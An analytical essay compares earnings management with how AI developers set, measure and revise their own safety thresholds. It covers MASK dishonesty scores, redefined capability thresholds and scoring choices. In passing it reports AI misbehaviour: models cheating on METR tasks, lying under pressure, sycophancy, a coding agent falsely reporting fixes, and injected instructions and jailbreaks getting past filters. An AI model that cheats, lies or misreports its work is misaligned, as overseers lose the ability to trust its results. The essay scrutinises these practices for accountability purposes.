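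The staff might instead have recorded false times. Gruber and his co-authors checked the final digit of each recorded wait, since accurate times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. They concluded that hospitals had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of the records. This check would miss a clerk who varied the false times. But 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and they could have avoided their fines by recording a few more false times if that had been easy.

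Some of the real changes did little for patients. After adjusting for the mix of patients, the researchers found that the target raised the share admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. These extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in the length of hospital stays, so many of them seem to have served mainly to end the wait that counted toward the target. This resembles moving an ordinary cost into special items, because the patient is still in the hospital but the target no longer applies. Total treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

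Measuring the effect on deaths was harder because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. The target moved some of them into the period before four hours, which would raise the death rate there even if their care had not changed. Suppose that 1,000 patients leave in the last hour before the limit:

| Without the target, they would have left | Patients | Death rate within 30 days | Expected deaths |
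|---|---|---|---|
| Before four hours | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| After four hours | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **2.8%** | **28** |

If 24 of them die, that is four fewer deaths than this mix of patients would otherwise have had. But the death rate before four hours has still risen from 2% to 2.4%, so someone making a simple comparison would wrongly blame the target.

Gruber and his co-authors made this adjustment with the real data and found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The version published in 2023 gives the same percentage. After a year the reduction was about 3%.

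The result depends on the assumption that the patients moved forward were typical of those who would have waited longer. Their ages and likelihood of arriving by ambulance were about what we would expect if they were typical, but their records of earlier illness were slightly worse. If they were sicker than average, the target saved more lives than estimated. The researchers also note that doctors had little opportunity to choose whom to move, since only three or four patients were close to the limit at a typical moment. The remaining worry is that patients who suddenly get worse may have to stay past four hours whatever the target, and earlier hospital records would not identify them. The patients moved forward would then be healthier than they looked, and the benefit would be smaller.

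Shorter waits are a more likely cause of the benefit than extra admissions. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effect on deaths was about the same. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers call this evidence strongly suggestive but say it does not establish cause. Their estimates also cover only the effect of the limit itself, given the staff and computer systems that hospitals had already introduced to meet it.

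### Control over the outcome and a second source of data

Thresholds affect figures on harm as well as profit, but a break in the data at a threshold can have different causes. City officials can't hold pollution at 149 micrograms, so a break at 150 is a reason to suspect their figures. A spike in waiting times just before 240 minutes is compatible with accurate records, because doctors can send a patient home after 239. An AI developer is more like the doctors, because it can keep training a model until the model's dishonesty rate is just below the limit.

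To separate false reporting from real change, researchers needed data that the reporter had not produced. For pollution, the data came from automatic monitors. For the hospitals, death records from the national statistics office showed a benefit that the waiting times alone could not have shown. A dishonesty rate would need both kinds of check. An outside tester could repeat the test to see whether the developer had reported the rate correctly. To learn whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to do well on that test, researchers would need other evidence, such as how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

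## From 2023: how AI developers set and measure their own safety thresholds

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and release if a model was about to become more dangerous before the matching protections were ready. According to the change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the testing rules were fairly specific at first. Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) or every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer before the next threshold.

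In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Each framework would set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable without adequate protections. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds and tests themselves.

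Anthropic soon found its own testing rules hard to follow. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step in writing. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models much less safe.

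In October 2024 Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed figures for elicitation and the buffer. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, it now had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold. It reasoned, sensibly, that hurrying makes tests worse and that a fixed test can miss a new danger. But the changes also gave the company more discretion over whether it had met its own rules.

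Other developers' frameworks also rely on judgement, as xAI's has since June 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in words. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### A threshold revised four times

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It had revised the threshold four times by July 2026:

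| Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
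| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped, and likely to accelerate further |

Readers could take the February wording to mean either a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the difference. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years would bring 81-fold growth, which is what Anthropic means by double the rate of progress. If doubling researchers' productivity doubled only the pace of efficiency gains, a year's growth would be 27-fold (3 × 9), equal to one and a half normal years. A company using the productivity reading would declare the threshold crossed much sooner.

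The July revision dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose models have been improving by 10 points a year on some index, and without AI's help the rate would now fall to 5 because other sources of progress are running out. If AI keeps the rate at 10, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Someone applying the April wording could conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Under the July wording, it would not have, because 10 points a year is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is weak evidence of that. The argument is reasonable, though the change makes the threshold harder to cross.

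The threshold now depends on a number that nobody can observe, the rate of progress without AI's help. Jones had the same problem when she estimated what a company's accruals would have been without earnings management. If models gain 15 points in a year, Anthropic would conclude that progress had more than doubled if it estimated a gain of 7 points without AI's help, but not if it estimated 8. An outsider with every test score still could not tell which estimate was right. Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

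### The choices behind a single score

Suppose a developer follows a simpler rule and adds protections if a model can complete at least half of 100 dangerous tasks. It first has to choose which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training) to test. If it tests an early checkpoint, the model it releases may be more capable. It also has to decide how much work to put into elicitation and how many attempts to allow per task. If the model has a 30% chance of completing each task, it will score about 30% with one attempt. With five attempts it will score about 83%, because it fails all five only 17% of the time. The gain is smaller if the model always completes some tasks and never completes others.

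The grader can also determine the result. If the model completes 54 of the 100 tasks but a strict grader rejects one correct solution in ten, the score falls to about 49%. Discarding tasks can have the same effect. If the model completes 52 tasks and the developer then discards 10 as faulty, 8 of which the model had completed, the score becomes 44 out of 90, also about 49%. The tasks may really have been faulty, but a developer has more reason to look for faults when the score is 52% than when it is 30%.

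Finally, the developer needs a rule for deciding whether the score puts the model below the threshold. With 46 out of 100 tasks completed, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 56%. A developer that goes by the best estimate will conclude that the model is below the 50% threshold, but one that first wants to rule out a rate of 50% cannot conclude this.

If each of these six choices has two defensible options, there are 64 ways to carry out the test. The developer may find the convenient option more convincing each time, like the manager who settles on a 4% estimate of bad debts, and so benefit without trying all 64 and publishing the lowest score.

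METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring choice can change a result. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some tasks, completing 40 honestly, failing 35 and cheating on 25. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the tester excludes the cheating attempts and 65% if cheating counts as success. A modest difference in success rates can produce a large difference in the time horizon. Suppose the success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. A counting rule that adds 5 points at every length will then double the time horizon, and one that adds 23 points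 will make it about 24 times as long, which is roughly the ratio between METR's highest and lowest figures.

METR had warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates are rough at best. METR is also an outside evaluator with no threshold to pass, and it published all three figures. The example shows how much discretion is available, but it is not evidence that anyone skewed a result. If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours and published only the first figure, readers would not have known that the other two exceeded the threshold.

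The direction of the incentive also differs from that in earnings reporting. Managers usually want to report more profit, with exceptions such as Jones's companies. An AI developer may want a low figure when it assesses a model's danger and a high one when it sells the model to customers. If customers and readers of the safety assessment see the same figure, the two incentives partly cancel. They cancel less when the developer uses separate tests for safety and marketing.

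### When AI models rate the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own models lead. It reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of this research, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

The February figure is low, so the rating model must rarely have mistaken human-led work for Claude-led work that month. If it had misclassified a tenth of the human-led work, the figure would have been about 10%. Such errors could still have become more common by August if Anthropic used a newer model as the rater, or if people and AI had begun to share the work in ways that were harder to classify. Having outsiders rate a sample from both months would help separate a change in the work from a change in the rating.

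Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy recommended that developers whose AI can automate research meet very high standards of evidence, because AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could have manipulated it. Accountants have no equivalent problem when they estimate how many unpaid bills will go bad, because the bills play no part in making the estimate.

### Three routes to a favourable result

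A developer can shade a safety result by choosing how to measure it, by changing what it does, or by changing what the result means. Each route has a counterpart in company accounts:

| Route | Counterpart in accounting | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement choices that leave the model unchanged | Discretionary accruals | Early checkpoint, weak elicitation, few attempts, strict grader, excluded tasks, convenient rule for the verdict |
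| Changes to the model, its monitoring or the test schedule | Real-activities manipulation | Training on a known test, checking fewer logs, testing less often |
| Changes of definition or scope | Moving ordinary costs into special items | Redefining a threshold, dropping a type of risk |

Measurement choices differ from accruals most clearly in what happens over time. Bookkeeping rules force accruals to reverse, but no such rule forces a developer to correct a wrong test score. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic acknowledged in its share offering documents that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Outsiders could learn of this error because the company disclosed it.

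Test scores also lack a counterpart to cash flow, which an analyst can subtract from earnings to see how much of the profit rests on estimates. To find out how much a dishonesty rate depends on the choice of prompt or grader, an outsider would need results from other prompts and graders.

A cut in research spending actually raises a company's profit that year, whereas a change in monitoring can improve a safety indicator without changing the quantity it is meant to track. Suppose a developer counts the dangerous conversations its staff find, and the staff start to read 10% of the logs instead of 20%. They will find about half as many, so the indicator improves, even though just as many take place and the protection is weaker. Training on a known test can have a similar effect if the model improves only on that test.

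The test schedule also gives developers a freedom that managers lack. A company's financial year ends on a fixed date whatever its profit, whereas a developer can postpone a release until the model passes. A developer can also go longer between tests. If it tests every six months instead of every three, a model that crosses a threshold just after a test can go unnoticed for up to six months instead of three. Anthropic lengthened its interval to get better tests, which may well have been worth the delay. To judge this, an outsider would need to compare the quality of the tests before and after the change.

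The consequences also fall on different people. A manager who sells goods at a discount in December will have less profit to report next year. A developer that monitors less saves money, and much of the added risk falls on people outside the company, so the developer has less reason than the manager to stop for its own sake.

Anthropic has changed definitions and scope in its policy several times. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing but no longer automatically to stronger protections. The company said the original level of ability did not justify those protections. In May 2025, the same month it activated a stronger set of protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Until then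 it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy gives no reason for the removal, but suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

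Developers can also change a threshold when it becomes hard to judge whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic did that month. On 10 February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the threshold two weeks later, which looks like convenient timing. However, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as crossing the threshold would have required, so it did not use the favourable verdict to avoid that work.

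When a manager relabels ordinary wages as a restructuring charge, the wages still reduce total earnings, and a suspicious analyst can add them back to ordinary costs. But when an AI developer removes a risk from its safety framework, that risk may not appear in any total. Companies also usually publish the previous year's figures next to the new ones, so readers can see what has changed, whereas AI developers rarely have a reason to retest an old model under a new definition.

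Outsiders can track changes to AI frameworks more easily than changes in a company's accounting. Anthropic publishes a change log and keeps old versions of its policy online, whereas a manager who relabels a cost will not announce it. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies showing every edit in its smaller updates, but it did not do so for the large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026. Some logged changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold in 2025 for help to state weapons programmes, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of shading.

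### Pressure to find that a capability is absent

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could place a very heavy burden on the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The thresholds Anthropic expected to reach next required security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state.

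In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting it so severely that the result would be similar. He therefore felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the protections were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

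Karnofsky took part in the work, so this is direct evidence of an incentive to shade risk assessments. It resembles the finance chiefs' answers about earnings, except that he was describing his own company. He had some motive to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his arguments for a change he had promoted for about a year. But an employee gains little by publicly admitting that his company's risk assessments were under such pressure. His opinion that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight than his report of the pressure, because people are often bad at noticing how pressure affects their judgement.

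Anthropic's decision to activate stronger protections in May 2025 is evidence on the other side. Karnofsky explained that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic could have used that uncertainty to claim that the threshold was some way off, but it chose the unfavourable verdict. However, it could put those protections in place without a long pause. The decision shows that Anthropic would accept a verdict that imposed a moderate burden, but it doesn't show what the company would have done about one that could stop its work.

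### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moves the security needed against hackers working for a state into the recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. If Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research, it must now pursue goals that include ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work and better methods for finding ways around its own safeguards. It must also publish risk reports on its progress, subject to outside review.

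Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over all its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

The cost-benefit account of earnings targets predicts less shading after such a change, because the company loses less by landing on the unfavourable side of the threshold. Anthropic should therefore now be more willing to declare that it has crossed the threshold. But the effect may be smaller than the texts suggest. Williams and Freund note that the old policy let the company lower its protections if competitors did not adopt similar ones, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If the managers thought so too, the old threshold gave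 them less reason to shade their results than it appeared to.

According to Zinner, Anthropic declared in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The declaration fits the prediction, since the same statement could have committed the company to a pause under the old policy.

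This is only one case, though, and there are other explanations. Anthropic's research may have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had appeared five days earlier, so a denial would have been harder to defend. Anthropic also made the statement in a document for investors, and a company can be liable for misleading them. Some investors may have welcomed news of such fast progress.

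Weaker consequences also make a threshold less useful for slowing development. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. In November 2026, however, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in developing new models, which it would review in January, as Tahiti Infos reported in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

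The cost-benefit account also suggests looking next for shading in the judgments that now trigger consequences a company wants to avoid. A delay now depends partly on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, so a company that doesn't want to delay has a reason to believe that its competitors are close. Version 3.1 required outside review of a report on such advanced models only if the public copy was "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's own officers, its board or its oversight trust decided whether it was.

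Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that was at least as effective at finding ways around its safeguards as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company had set the goal, built the system and carried out the comparison itself.

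## Published AI safety results close to their thresholds

Outsiders can seldom see how close a result came to a threshold stated in words. xAI's limit on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, was a number. From August 2025 until June 2026, the company's stated condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 0.50. These are some of the rates it published during that period and just after it:

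| Model | Date | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 0.43 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 0.719 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 0.46 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 0.49 | 0.46–0.52 |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 0.27 | – |
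| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.0067 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.0190 | – |

The intervals assume 1,000 questions, the number xAI gave for the original test. The company did not say how many questions the later versions contain. Seven scores on three versions of a test are far too few to look for bunching, so we can only examine the circumstances of each score.

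### Grok 4 and the choice of the limit

xAI (2025) set the limit in a framework dated 20 August 2025. Grok 4's score appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a document on the model's tests and safeguards with the same date. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company published the two together. Grok 4 itself was already public by then. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had pointed out the missing safety report on 17 July. A draft framework that xAI (2025) issued in February had promised an updated version within three months, but the company took six.

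xAI therefore almost certainly knew Grok 4's score when it published the limit. It may still have chosen the limit earlier, since "less than half the time" is an obvious round number. Either way, Grok 4's pass says little about whether the limit constrained xAI. A company that announced its profit target on the same day as its profit would also be likely to meet it. Only later models could put the limit to a real test.

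xAI obtained the score of 0.43 with an instruction to be honest in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. It reported that this instruction sharply reduced deception, but gave no rate without it. If the instruction lowered the rate by more than seven points, Grok 4 would have failed without it. xAI did release the model with the instruction, so including it in the test was reasonable. The score may be a poor guide, though, to how the model behaves for business customers who write their own system prompts.

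xAI calculated the dishonesty rate by dividing the number of questions on which the model contradicted a consistent belief by the total number of questions, including those on which it had no consistent belief. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of them. Its dishonesty rate is 0.43, but it lied on 54% of the questions where it had a consistent belief. A limit of 0.50 is therefore less strict than it sounds if a model's beliefs are often inconsistent. xAI took this method from the MASK paper, so it did not pick the denominator to suit itself.

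### Grok Code Fast 1, a model over the limit

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 0.719. At that rate, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) on 1,000 questions is about 0.014. The score was about 15 standard errors above the limit, so chance can't explain it.

xAI gave two reasons for releasing the model anyway, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the MASK results raised no serious concern. The post's author replied that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its own rule, and questioned why a coding agent would be exempt from worries about losing control of AI.

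The first reason has some merit, because a dishonest model can do less damage if it is less capable. But xAI's sentence setting the limit made no exception for weaker models or for programming, and an exception is more convincing if a company writes it before it sees the score. The second reason looks weaker now. Programmers who delegate work to an agent have an obvious interest in its honesty, and by July 2026 xAI had built FalseClaimBench, which tests whether a coding agent reports edits or fixes that it never made. Grok 4.5 scored 84% on this test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), so even then its reports were not fully reliable.

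xAI did not shade this number. It published a score far on the wrong side of its limit and argued that the limit did not matter for this model, much as a manager might publish a cost but label it as a special item. This also bears on the scores that followed, because if xAI could release a model at 0.719, a score of 0.51 need not have stopped a release either.

### Grok 4.1 at 0.49

Grok 4.1 came in two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the reasoning version had a dishonesty rate of 0.49, one point below the limit. With 1,000 questions:

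standard error = √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

95% interval = 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.016 ≈ 0.46 to 0.52

The interval treats the 1,000 questions as a sample of all the situations in which someone might press the model to lie. A model that lies in half of those situations would score 0.49 or lower more than a quarter of the time. A score of about 0.47 or less, like that of the version without reasoning, would have shown with reasonable confidence that the underlying rate was below 0.50. A test would need nearly 10,000 questions to measure the rate to within one percentage point.

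Read literally, xAI's rule limits only the score on these 1,000 questions, so 0.49 passes. But the rule was meant to address the risk of losing control of a model, and models are released for much more than answering these questions. If the limit also applies to that wider use, the score does not establish that Grok 4.1 met it.

It also doesn't establish that xAI shaded the result. xAI published five scores in the table while the limit applied, and one close pass among five is not remarkable. If honest scores were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, each would have a 4% chance of landing within two points below the limit, and the chance that at least one of five did so would be about 18%.

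However, a developer can shade a close result with little effort. A model with an underlying rate of 0.51 would pass about one time in four on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions. Reporting the best of three such samples would raise the chance of passing to nearly 60%. Repeating the same questions helps less, because the model will answer many of them the same way each time. There is no sign that xAI did either, but the published score would look the same if it had.

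The rise from Grok 4's 0.43 is probably too large to be chance. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had lowered the rate at which it lies. The comparison was presumably with Grok 4.1 before that training, for which xAI gave no figure. Sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer, rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 in the reasoning version and 0.23 in the other. xAI had no limit on sycophancy, although it had said it planned to add limits on other tests.

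Grok 4.1 scored much worse than Grok 4 on the measure without a limit, and just within the limit on the other. The simplest explanation is that Grok 4.1 was more inclined to please people, which affected both scores. The pattern could make a reader suspicious, but the two tests measure different behaviour on different scales, and xAI put both results in the same table.

xAI's other numerical limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, is even harder to check. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported how often an input filter, which blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, let such questions through:

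| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 3% | 0% |
| With an attack designed to get past the filter | 20% | 12% |

Without an attack, the filter alone would keep xAI within its limit. Under attack, staying within it would require the model itself to refuse more than three-quarters of the biology questions that got past the filter. The card does not give the model's refusal rate on those questions. The framework did not specify whether the limit covered attacks, so the same system could pass or fail depending on whether they were counted, and readers were not shown that choice.

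### Changes to the test after Grok 4.1

xAI tested Grok 4.20 in April 2026 on what it called a modified version of MASK, without describing the modification. It put the new score of 0.27 beside Grok 4's 0.43 and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. If xAI had retested Grok 4 on the modified version, getting exactly 0.43 again would be something of a coincidence, so it probably copied the old score. In that case the comparison mixes a change in the model with a change in the test.

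This may not matter for the limit, because the modification would have had to lower the rate by 23 points to turn a failure into a pass. Other results also suggest a real improvement. In xAI's own audit, Grok 4.20 confirmed users' delusions in 2% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1, and acted against users' interests less often. xAI also published some results that got worse. Attacks that hide instructions in a model's tools or data succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1.

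Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several copies of the model work together. xAI gave no MASK score for that mode, because the test replaces the system prompt and so interferes with the instructions that each copy needs. This technical problem is plausible, but it meant that xAI released the mode without a score to compare with the limit, which still applied.

Two weeks after dropping the limit, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5, or 0.0067 on the earlier scale. The new test, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. xAI described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

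A good argument for the new grading is that a model playing a character at a user's request may not be lying, just as an actor who says "I am the King of Denmark" is not. But MASK uses instructions to pressure the model, and the difference between playing a role and lying on instruction can be slight. If the instructions make the model a company spokesman and it denies a product fault it knows about, one grader may call that role-playing and another may call it lying.

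If Grok 4.5 behaved just like Grok 4.20, about 97% of the answers that previously counted as lies must have passed under the new grading. The model may also have become much more honest. The company could have let outsiders separate the two effects by publishing one model's score under both gradings. The test seems to have changed in other ways too, because no whole number of lies in 1,000 questions gives 0.67%. The company must have used a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

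Some companies now report that a model is below a safety threshold without publishing the threshold. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, where human experts score about 22%, and said that the model's knowledge was below the safety thresholds in its framework. The June 2026 framework describes the company's biology tests only in general terms, so readers can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

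### Corrected results

The Grok 4 card reported that the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that a settings error had limited its earlier tests to the English requests. With all the languages included, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests and the other version answered 5%.

This was an incomplete restatement. A company that restates its accounts normally gives the corrected profit for the earlier year. xAI warned that the old and new figures were not comparable but did not publish a corrected figure for Grok 4, so readers still don't know whether Grok 4 also answered several per cent of harmful requests while its card reported zero.

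The correction is still some evidence of good faith. The error had probably made the earlier models look safer, and outsiders would have had difficulty finding it because the requests were private. The new table also includes an odd result that outsiders could question. Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests when xAI added a jailbreak, a trick meant to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks may have made the requests easier to recognise, or the two rows may have come from different requests.

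At least one mistake in these documents made the company's model look worse. In the first Grok 4.5 card, the model scored 85.3% on a test of answering questions by web search. A revised version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, gave 38.4% for the model and 40.7% for a competitor. These are exactly the two models' scores on an unrelated database test in the same document, and the August card for Grok 4.6 went back to 85.3%. Someone almost certainly copied the wrong numbers, so an outsider who treated every unexplained change as shading would have misread this one.

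The MASK score for Grok 4.6 has also changed. The revised card of 17 August gives it as 1.90%, and a note in the card says that SpaceXAI corrected the results of four tests, including MASK. The card gives neither the reason for the correction nor the earlier score, so readers without the first version, published five days earlier, can't tell whether the correction helped or hurt the company.

### Google's new threshold and harder test

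Google changed both a threshold and a test in 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set the first cyber threshold at a model that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. That spring, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level but had not crossed the threshold, and that a model might cross the threshold in the following months. In September, Google redefined the threshold as a model that could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

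Google said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. A model that cut criminals' cost of preparing an attack from $600,000 to $50,000 would cross the old threshold even if no criminal wanted to carry out that attack. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but it leaves more to Google's judgement, because Google has to estimate how many more people would attempt the attack, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

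In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set and none of the 13 in a new, more difficult set. Google concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

A critic can read this as Google moving its limit. Google knew that its models were close to it, rewrote the definition, introduced a test that the next model failed completely, and then announced a favourable verdict. The defence is that the older test could hardly distinguish a model that solved 11 of 12 challenges from a much stronger one, so Google would have needed a harder test whatever verdict it preferred.

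The two results are consistent with both readings. They are also imprecise, since a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in twenty. But Google published the old result beside the new one, which xAI did not do when it changed MASK, so readers can see that Gemini 3 Pro did not become less capable when the test changed. To judge the verdict, they would also need to know how many of the new challenges a model would have to solve to cross the threshold, and whether Google set that number before it ran the test.

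### What GPT-5.3-Codex's "High" rating required

A developer can also accept an unfavourable rating but dispute its consequences. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, the first of its models to be treated this way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, rather than against criminals using it. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the California law requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks.

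OpenAI denied this. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no definitive test of such autonomy but judged from indirect evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as a view of the risk, because a model that can write an attack but can't pursue a plan for days is less likely to cause a disaster by itself. But OpenAI explained its interpretation when it released the model, and by then it knew what the stricter reading would require. This is similar to a borrower admitting to exceeding a debt limit and then arguing that the limit applies only if profits have also fallen. The borrower may be right about the contract, but the clarification would have been more credible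 before the breach.

OpenAI chose the unfavourable rating, so an outsider who looked only for suspicious ratings would have missed this dispute. The two sides disagreed about a second condition that neither could measure well.

### Precautionary declarations

GPT-5.3-Codex is one of several models that developers treated as above a safety threshold without proof that they had crossed it. Anthropic did the same when it activated stronger protections in May 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber capability, the higher of its two levels.

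The precautionary declarations are good evidence that developers do not always resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. They are weaker evidence about doubtful cases in general, because a developer announces the protections it has activated but may say little about a close decision that went the other way. An unfavourable rating can also bring the developer some benefit, since it advertises a powerful model.

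The declarations may also have become easier to make as their consequences became less severe, as the cost-benefit account of earnings targets would predict. OpenAI's three declarations all came after April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic made its declaration about automated research after it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the rewrite removed much of the pressure that Karnofsky had described. But Anthropic's May 2025 declaration came nine months before the rewrite.

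The Critical rating also fits the prediction less well than the others. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, a much heavier consequence than that of a High rating. The rating's actual effect on OpenAI depends on which safeguards it had ready and how it interpreted its own rules.

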